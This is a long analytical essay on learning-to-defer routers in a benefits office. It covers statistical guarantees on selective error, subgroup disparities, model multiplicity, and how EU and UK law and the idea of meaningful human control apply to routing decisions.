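Suppose the benefits office wants to promise that its software will get no more than 2% of its decisions wrong. The quantity in this promise is the selective risk, the error rate among the cases that the machine decides. *Learn then Test* (2021) defines it as

P(the machine's answer is wrong | the machine decides).

The router owner can control this number by choosing the threshold using held-back claims, which developers did not use for training and whose right answers are known. How much this kind of statistical control can guarantee is a separate question from whether it is morally sufficient.

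### Promises about the average

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm for making such guarantees about deep networks. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate and a permitted chance of missing that target, and searches for a confidence threshold that meets it.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to image classification. The developers fix a list of candidate thresholds before they look at any of the right answers. For each candidate, they count the cases the machine would decide, m, and its errors among them, k. From m and k they calculate an upper bound on the error rate, roughly the highest rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. They then choose the threshold that leaves the most cases to the machine while keeping the bound low enough.

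Suppose 900 of the office's held-back claims pass a threshold and the software gets nine of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher. If the office had considered only this threshold, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7%, which is low enough for the promise. If it had tried 21 thresholds, one of them might look good by chance, so the office would have to divide its 5% chance of failure among them. The bound would then rise to about 2.3%, which is too high, and the office would need a stricter threshold or more checked claims. But the bounds would hold for all 21 thresholds at once, so the owner could later switch to another one and already know its bound.

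The conformal system in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) gives each case a set of plausible answers, built so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. If the set has one answer, the machine decides; otherwise, the case goes to a human expert. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the machine's accuracy on the cases it decides can be lower. If it decides half of all cases, every failure could fall in that half, and its error rate there could be 10%.

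An owner may also be unable to meet both an error target and a limit on reviews. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) aims to meet targets for both error and coverage, partly by returning several possible answers for some of the cases it accepts. A benefits office can't use several answers, because it has to either grant or refuse each claim. If staffing fixes the number of reviews, the office has to accept the resulting error rate, improve the software or automate less.

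The guarantee also depends on whether the promise limits the expected total loss over all the cases a machine decides or the expected loss per case, a distinction made in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026). At a 2% error rate, software that decides 9,000 claims a month makes 180 errors. If the number of claims doubles, the office can keep its promise about the rate and still wrong twice as many people.

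All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. *ShiftGuard* requires both to be independent draws from the same population. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past and future cases together would make no statistical difference. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this as the only assumption conformal methods make about the data. The 800 unfamiliar claims that arrived after a new regulation would violate it. So would calibrating only on claims that caseworkers had reviewed, because the router chose those claims for being unusual.

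*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a running upper bound on the software's error rate over a window of recent cases. But caseworkers have to find the right answers for some of the claims the software has just decided, which leaves them less time for deferred claims.

The guarantee also holds only for a particular pairing of predictor and router. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proves that for any predictor short of the best possible one, some way of choosing its cases makes it do worse on them than a single fixed guess. So a supplier's overall accuracy figure doesn't guarantee how well the software will do on the claims that this office's router leaves to it.

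### Who is inside the average?

A 2% error rate among 9,000 machine-decided claims means 180 wrong decisions. Suppose 450 of the claimants, or 5%, are self-employed with irregular incomes, and the software gets 30% of their claims wrong. That accounts for 135 of the errors. The other 8,550 claimants share the remaining 45, an error rate of about 0.5%. The office has kept its promise, although nearly a third of one group got the wrong decision.

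If the average error rate is r, the error rate in a group that makes up a share q of the cases can be as high as r/q. When r is 2%, the error rate can reach 40% in a group that makes up 5% of the cases, and 100% in a group that makes up 2% or less. A guarantee on the average error rate therefore puts no limit on the chance of error for one particular person.

In the earlier example with 800 reviews, the software's average error rate of 3.9% likewise doesn't show that the rate is 1% in group A and 15% in group C.

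Deferring more cases does not always close such gaps. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low generally raises average accuracy but can widen the difference between groups. This can happen if the classifier has low confidence in its mistakes on most people but high confidence in its mistakes on a minority, because a stricter threshold then removes only the low-confidence mistakes. The problem was smaller for models that were equally accurate across groups before abstaining.

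Madras and colleagues found a more encouraging result for routers that also model the human. Their deferring systems that were most accurate overall were also the most accurate for the worst-served subgroup. But they simulated the human decisions, and a real caseworker may be weak on the same claims as the software.

### Why not a promise for each kind of person?

The owner can make a separate promise to any group the office can name in advance, if it has enough checked claims from that group. To be 95% confident that the software's error rate on a group is below 2%, the office needs at least 149 checked claims from it, and the software must get every one right.

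This soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no questions on a form divide claimants into 1,024 types, and 149 claims of each type come to more than 150,000. If the form also asks for exact income, the office may never see two claimants of the same type.

This difficulty has a mathematical basis. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), by Barber and colleagues, starts from the worry that an average guarantee can leave whole subgroups of patients with inaccurate predictions. A guarantee for each combination of features, with no assumptions about how features and outcomes are related, would be better. The paper credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that such a guarantee is impossible in any useful sense. When features vary continuously and the method predicts a number, any method that gives this guarantee has prediction ranges of infinite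 expected length.

The reason is that a sample of any size could miss a small group of people for whom everything works differently. A method that has to be right for every possible population must allow for such a group around every person, so it has to give everyone an answer too vague to be wrong. In a benefits office, the equivalent is "grant or refuse", which means deferring the claim. A router that had to keep a 2% promise to every type of claimant in every possible population would send practically everyone to a caseworker.

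*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later work showing that even weaker versions of the individual guarantee are hard to achieve. Statisticians can do better if they assume that outcomes change smoothly with features. For example, they might reasonably assume that people with monthly incomes of 1,000 and 1,001 are much alike. But the office would have to justify the assumption for each feature, because benefit rules often have sharp cut-offs, where one more unit of income or one more day of residence changes the right answer.

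### Equally accurate models, different answers

A guarantee about the average error rate, even if fully met, doesn't determine which people the errors affect. Developers can often build many models that are almost equally accurate but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced two measures of how much predictions differ between models with similar error rates. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction could change if the developers replaced their model with a single competitor. The researchers calculated both for simple linear models on eight American datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court. They counted a model as a competitor if its error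 rate was within one percentage point of the best.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In COMPAS, a well-known dataset from Florida, 44% of people would have got a different prediction from at least one competing model, and switching to just one of those models could change 17% of predictions. On the related task of predicting rearrest for a violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

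These were hard prediction problems, and the models got about a third of people wrong. Two models, like the software and a caseworker, disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so if the best model has an error rate of r and a competitor is at most ε worse, they disagree on at most

2r + ε

of cases. That allows for a lot of disagreement when r is a third, but for only about 5% when r is 2% and ε is one percentage point. An office that leaves only easy claims to its software therefore also limits how many answers one change of model can alter. Ambiguity can still be higher, because each competitor may get different people wrong.

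More recent evidence suggests that the problem can be milder than the worst case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random agreed on about 91% of people. They also proved that this average could in theory be as low as about 54% for 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, which is roughly the error rate of similar models in the study.

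The models weighted the facts about a prisoner very differently, but they tended to make the same mistakes. They disagreed mostly about people close to the line between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress.

But the 91% is an average over pairs of models. Only about 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models. The remaining 30% or so is well within the range Marx and colleagues found, and may be an underestimate, because Singh and Castillo did not search for every possible competing model. When Marx and colleagues tried a similar, less thorough search on the Florida data, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%.

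Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with their single models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. A benefits office could similarly refuse a claim only if all its models agreed. This would make the decision less arbitrary for the claimant, but it would also give more weight to avoiding wrongful refusals, and someone would have to justify that choice.

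### Do people correct for the choice of model?

If a human makes the final decision, the choice of model may matter less. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past admissions and one on two years. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

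When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The officers apparently treated the score as one piece of information among many. But the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would matter to these applicants because only about 4% of them got in when officers saw the lower score.

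The university did not use the scores to admit, reject or route anyone. Officers read each application with its essays and recommendation letters, so they had a basis for overriding a score that seemed wrong. Nobody reviews the claims that a router leaves to software. The experiment is therefore evidence that experienced reviewers can compensate for arbitrary differences between models, so it matters more who gets a reviewer.

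### Equally good routers

These studies concern predictions, so they do not directly show how often equally good routers treat the same person differently. If two routers can each defer up to 10% of claims, choosing one over the other changes who decides for at most 2,000 of the office's 10,000 claimants. That happens when they use their full budgets on entirely different claims, and even then those claimants would not necessarily get a different result.

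Group C gives a more realistic figure. In the earlier example with 1,000 reviews, the office could review only 200 of the group's 1,200 tied claims. If two routers each pick 200 at random, about 33 claims will be picked by both, and about 333 people will get a caseworker under one router and software under the other. Given the earlier range for disagreements in group C, between 23 and 77 of those people would also get a different result, even though neither router would be better on any measure of overall performance.

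A real router would probably separate the claims by something other than a random draw, such as tiny differences in score that depend on the order of its training data. To a claimant, that is just as arbitrary as a draw but harder to notice.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026). The researchers trained 100 similarly accurate versions of a language model that differed only in the random elements of training. One task was to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. An automated check sent an answer to a human if it was close to 50–50 or if it shifted when the researchers slightly altered the input.

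On average, about 40% of a single model's errors received no human review. Averaging three models cut this to about 25%, and averaging all 100 cut it to about 15%. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement. Single models also varied more in which answers they sent for review, so when an owner trains only one, chance influences which mistakes a human will see.

The comparison has limits. Single models also sent fewer correct answers for unnecessary review, so part of the difference may come from reviewing less rather than choosing worse. The researchers assumed the human reviewer was always right, and their main results do not show how many individual cases switched between being reviewed and not being reviewed. Averaging models also can't catch an error they all share.

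There is also a theoretical reason to doubt individual routes. Some methods label each past case "defer" or "don't defer" and train a router to imitate the labels. Charusaie and Samadi prove that these labels can look identical in two populations that need different routers. The best router for each population gets at most a third of that population's cases wrong, but it gets two thirds wrong in the other population. The labels lose information because they don't record separately whether the human was right and whether the machine was, so one label has to cover ties, where both were right or both wrong, as well as cases that only one of them got right.

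The same paper's results for averages are more encouraging. If a router trained with the paper's method stays within a limit on past cases, such as a review budget or a maximum gap between two groups, it will probably come close to meeting that limit on new cases. The possible overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of past cases, provided the router's estimates are accurate.

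An owner can at least find out which routing decisions are doubtful. Fang and Nalisnick apply conformal prediction to the router itself, so that it can output "defer", "don't defer" or both, where "both" means the data are not enough to determine who should decide. In their tests, which included image and hate-speech classification, using this uncertainty led to safer decisions. The benefits office could send its doubtful claims to caseworkers if it had enough caseworkers. But standard conformal guarantees also hold only on average, so the router could still output only the wrong option for a particular claimant.

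### Guaranteeing the decider

One thing an owner can guarantee about a single case is who decides it. Charusaie and Samadi's framework allows rules that force deferral on specified inputs. The office could require a caseworker to decide every claim from someone who reports a disability, or every claim the software would refuse. Such a rule needs no assumption about future claims, and it applies to unusual and typical claimants alike.

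It can also be expensive or slow. If the software would refuse 3,000 claims a month and the office can review only 1,000, it has to hire more people or let the rest wait. Review also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In the earlier example, caseworkers still get 12% of group D's claims wrong, and that figure is also an average.

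## Where does the law locate the decision?

The law can require that a human decide certain claims. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

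If the benefits office were in the EU, Article 22 would cover the 9,000 claims its software decides each month, whether it grants or refuses them. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, points out that the EU's parallel rules for law enforcement mention "adverse" legal effects, while Article 22 does not. The office would need a law that authorises the automation, because it has no contract with claimants and someone who needs the money can hardly refuse consent freely.

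It is less clear how the law treats the router, which neither grants nor refuses anything.

### Human input for some people

Caseworkers decide one claim in ten, so the office could say that its process is not "solely" automated. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) calls this problem selective automation and lists it among five complications in applying Article 22 to multi-stage processes. Hildebrandt (2022) explains in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, that a process can have human input as a whole even though some people's cases receive none.

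The wording of Article 22 favours asking whether a human took part in the decision on a particular claim, because the right belongs to an individual and concerns a decision about that individual. For nine claimants in ten, no human did. If a court instead asked whether humans take part in the office's process as a whole, the office could point to its caseworkers and the 1,000 claims they decide.

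On the first reading, the office could cut its review budget from 10% to 1% and still say that humans are involved. On the second, each cut subjects more people to automated decisions. Cutting reviews from 2,000 to 800 a month adds 1,200 people a month, and the office needs a legal basis and safeguards for each of them. By choosing the threshold, the router owner therefore also determines which legal protections a claimant has.

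Selective automation is harder to detect when a human signs off on every case. Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined applicants rated higher-risk more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as Palmiotto reports. The Home Office agreed to stop using it before a court could hear the case. If officials in such a system barely glance at low-risk files, those applicants get little more human judgment than people whose cases a router leaves to software, even though the records show a human decision for everyone.

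Legislators sometimes specify which cases software can decide and which need a human. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, software issues an authorisation if its checks find no match against databases and risk profiles. National officials decide all other applications, which protects travellers from automated refusal. However, the software still determines which applications officials examine.

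Binns and Veale's other complications also apply to the benefits office. One is that a refusal may depend on the software's estimate, the routing score, the threshold and the final ruling, and Article 22 does not specify which of these is "the decision". Another is whether an effect must actually happen or only be possible. The choice of decider changes the result for between 428 and 1,132 of the 10,000 claims, but the office can't tell which ones. If only actual effects counted, nobody could know in advance which claimants the law protected from a bad route.

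Automation early in a process can also rule out results that a human might have chosen later. For example, a caseworker may never see a claim she would have granted. Finally, people who focus on the last step can overlook the earlier ones. An investigator who starts from a refusal letter may examine the software's estimate closely without asking why no caseworker read the claim. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes.

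### The SCHUFA ruling

Two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine where a decision was made when two organisations had a part in it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weightings secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

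In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that the processing was automated. For the effect, it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which meant the score played a "determining role".

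The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the bank generally would not have it.

### Is choosing the decider a decision?

The ruling matters for the step in which the router leaves a claim to the software or sends it to a caseworker. The software's later grants and refusals are automated decisions with or without the ruling.

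A router works much like SCHUFA's credit scoring. It calculates a number from someone's personal data, and the office acts on that number every time. But a poor credit score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas a routing score determines who decides and usually doesn't affect the result. In group C, the choice of decider changes the result for between 7% and 23% of claimants.

The Court's concern about a gap also has less force when software decides the claim. The benefits office runs both the router and the software, so a claimant can already ask it about the automated refusal. Treating the routing as a second decision would add little, unless the office left the router out of its explanation.

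The case for treating routing as a decision is stronger when the router sends someone's case to a human. Dutch applicants whom the tax authority's model selected for checking could wait months for a first payment. An automated score caused that delay, which could significantly affect a family whatever the caseworker eventually decided. Anyone who looked only at the caseworker's ruling would find no automated decision, which is close to the gap that worried the Court.

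A good objection to extending the ruling this far is that a broad reading of Article 22 could make the word "solely" superfluous. Davis and Schwemer (2023) acknowledged this risk in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, even though they argued for a broad reading shortly before the judgment. If every automated step before a human ruling were a decision, Article 22 would cover many processes in which a human has real control. They also cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who distinguishes decisions from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". A router heads off human decision-making on 9,000 claims a month, so on Bygrave's account it would fall outside Article 22.

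Interpretations differ on how far the ruling goes. Palmiotto considers SCHUFA a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no real discretion, and expects courts to find "determining role" harder to apply in other cases. Hamburg's data protection authority took a broader view on the day of the judgment. According to DataGuidance, the authority said AI suggestions could count as decisions if they play a significant role in the process. A routing score would meet that test more easily than the Court's.

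Even if routing is not a decision, the judgment may still affect how an office can set its router. The Court said a national law authorising automated decisions must require organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Since deferral can reduce errors, a claimant could argue that a carelessly set threshold breaches such a law. But a duty to minimise errors does not determine how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant.

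A claimant may also struggle to find out about the threshold. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, report that under a later CJEU case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), people must get enough information to check a decision's accuracy and see a verifiable link between the method and the result. An office could arguably meet this standard by explaining how its software assessed a claim, without mentioning the threshold that kept the claim from a caseworker.

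The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change. The Council was still discussing a revised text in late May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The existing Article 22 continues to apply unless the EU adopts an amendment.

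### The AI Act divides oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and only indirectly the individual decisions they make. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

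Neither article generally requires a human to consider every case, although Article 14 does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. An official who monitors error rates and can halt the system might therefore provide much of the required oversight without reading any claims. Control over the rule counts for more under these articles than under Article 22.

The division also leaves room for dispute about who is responsible for the threshold. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as requiring humans to review at least 10% of claims. If the provider specifies nothing, the threshold may depend on the office's staffing, and the provider and deployer can each blame the other when something goes wrong. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's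 duties. But a change the provider planned for in its original assessment is not a substantial modification, so an office that moves an adjustable threshold within the planned range would probably remain a deployer.

A company that sells only a router might argue, as the Home Office did, that its product merely allocates cases. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A router that scores claimants from their personal data may well be profiling them. Its supplier could reply that the score measures the software's reliability, not anything about the claimant.

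These duties do not yet apply to benefits systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the category that includes public benefits, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

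### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so the office would have less freedom to automate disability claims. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

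Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It also allows a government minister to specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a draft interpretation in March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects the human to have the training to understand the system, the authority to change the result, and a chance to do so before the decision takes effect. This test applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. Having caseworkers decide 1,000 claims would therefore not make the other 9,000 human decisions,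 which resolves the problem of selective automation in the individual's favour.

The draft also gives little weight to rule-level control. It does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because that happens long before any case arises. On this view, a manager who sets the router's threshold in January is not meaningfully involved in deciding a claim that arrives in June.

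However, the ICO also says that a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has set. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A rule that sends every claim from a person with a disability to a caseworker looks similar, but a learned router differs because it evaluates personal information to produce its score, and the ICO treats that kind of evaluation as a sign of a decision. Even if a human chose the 0.10 threshold, that probably doesn't make everything the router does with it a human decision.

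When an organisation's decisions might significantly affect people, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell which people they will significantly affect. The benefits office can't make that distinction for its routes.

People whom the software refuses can still ask for a caseworker afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this "human intervention", as distinct from "human involvement", which happens while the decision is being made. Intervention lets claimants reach a caseworker even if the router didn't send them to one, but it uses the same staff. If 5% of the 9,000 people with automated decisions asked for intervention, caseworkers would have 450 reviews a month on top of the 1,000 the router sends them. An owner who sets the threshold without allowing for these requests will create a backlog or rushed reviews.

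The rules also give organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. If they can show meaningful human involvement, the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this rewards token review. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that at many organisations that claimed to have human review in recruitment, the review was often "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied". Pure deferral has an advantage here, because a caseworker who never sees the machine's answer can't simply approve it. But a claimant whose file goes to a careless caseworker could have fewer data protection rights than one the software refused.

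The test is looser for Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The opportunity appears to count even if nobody uses it. If an analyst could recall any case from the software but never did, the agency could argue that none of its decisions were entirely automated.

Some of this may change. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account once it is final.

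### When groups get different routes

Equality law can apply to a threshold whether or not routing counts as a decision. A rule that treats everyone the same on its face, as most thresholds do, can still be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. The Act restricts any "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

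*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found in 2020 that letting the image and language models of the time abstain could substantially widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. In one task, a model judged how two sentences were logically related. When it could abstain on half of all cases, its accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

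The gaps come from confident mistakes about a minority. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed or treated. The study measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept, so it does not show how people fared when a human took over.

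Sargeant and colleagues examine the opposite problem, in which a group gets too many uncertain predictions. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

where p is the model's estimated probability of one of two outcomes. Entropy is 1 when the model is split 50–50 and 0 when it is certain. At 80% confidence it is about 0.72, so an entropy threshold of 0.72 selects the same cases as an 80% confidence cut-off.

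In the paper's set-up, a human decides every case with help from a model. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds uncertain predictions and the human decides those cases alone. Under "selective friction", the human sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. The paper uses legal argument, not an experiment, to analyse how British law would treat each design in consumer lending and in predicting reoffending.

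Suppose 1,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 claimants are foreign nationals with short local records, and the router defers 300 of them and 700 of the other 9,000. Foreign nationals are then almost four times as likely to have their claims deferred (30% against 8%), even though nobody gave the router a rule about nationality.

Sargeant and colleagues think sending cases to human review because the model is uncertain is unlikely to be direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, since uncertainty also depends on many other things. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. In their lending example, people from under-represented groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The claim is stronger if the uncertainty comes from poor calibration for that group, which the developers could have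 corrected.

To justify withholding predictions, the organisation would have to show that humans deciding alone make fewer errors on these cases. It would also have to explain why less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, or flagging uncertain predictions, would not work. Sargeant and colleagues consider flagging legally safer because everyone goes through the same process and the human keeps the model's information. Flagging could still be unlawful if reviewers responded by refusing more people from a protected group.

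They are unsure whether flagging leads to better decisions. They worry, for example, that a reviewer will see an uncertain but favourable prediction and refuse the person anyway. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife-photograph experiment, seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate, so the legally safer design could even produce more mistakes.

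The argument needs some adjustment for a deferral router. Flagging requires a human for every case, and the benefits office has enough caseworkers for only a tenth of its claims. The office could show caseworkers flagged predictions on the deferred claims, but that would not change who gets a caseworker. It is also less obvious which group is worse off. In group D, caseworkers make far fewer errors than the software, so people whose claims are deferred may wait longer but get better decisions. A group whose claims are rarely deferred might have the stronger complaint. To assess either complaint, a court would need each group's error rates and waiting times under both the caseworkers and the software.

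Public bodies have to look into such differences before anyone complains. Under the public sector equality duty, they must consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. The finding did not require proof that it was. Sargeant and colleagues say that the duty begins when a body buys a system and continues for as long as the system is in use. Before adopting a router, a British benefits office would therefore have to ask which groups' cases it defers, and the office would have to keep checking as the threshold and the claimants change.

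## Can control of the router count as meaningful human control over the cases?

Britain's data protection regulator would not count setting a threshold in January as meaningful involvement in a claim that arrives in June. But that is an interpretation of one statute, and meaningful human control is a separate idea that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it was central to United Nations talks by 2014.

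Article 36's principle is that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that the principle won wide support and quotes a UN analysis, according to which the principle implicitly makes humans responsible for decisions about "each individual attack".

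That emphasis poses a difficulty for anyone who controls only a rule. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) describes weapons that strike whatever fits a generalised "target profile", so that the user does not choose or even know the specific target, and traces the weapons' legal and ethical problems to this feature. A router owner also works with profiles. In the benefits office, the owner chooses what kind of claim the software will decide without knowing whose claims those will be.

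### A decision on each attack, or a sound procedure?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views of what control over a weapon requires. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda holds that commanders can keep control with no human involved in the attack itself, if they have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Commanders who follow it use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, responsibility for the result still leads back to that choice.

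In the benefits office, Asaro's view would require a caseworker to decide every claim, while Roorda's would require a careful decision about which claims to leave to the software.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Requiring generals to consider all this does not make them able to do it.

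Roorda's argument is also harder to apply to a router. A targeting procedure covers a particular operation, whereas a threshold may stay in use for months while the claims, software and staff change. For the argument to apply, a router's owner would have to specify which claims and what period the threshold covers, and reconsider it when circumstances change.

Governments have not chosen between these views. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. That could mean a human decision on each attack in a crowded city but much looser control at sea, so the phrase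 is compatible with both Asaro's view and Roorda's.

In these talks, good design matters mostly because it helps people control weapons during use. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key part of meaningful human control. In a United Nations transcript of the experts' second session of 2026, one delegate says that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. In another United Nations transcript, Greece insists that the use of these weapons remain subject to human judgement and control, under a human chain of command.

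A router owner could be a designer or a user in this sense. A manager who adjusts the threshold every month as the queue changes is using the system, while a supplier whose default setting nobody changes has only designed it. The talks therefore support the manager's claim to be in control more than the supplier's.

The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a legal standard that a benefits office could borrow. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because major military powers including the United States and Russia opposed one. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether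 to make it binding.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that engineers could design for. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them going outside to help an injured stranger fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions, tracking and tracing, that the whole system of people and machines must meet.

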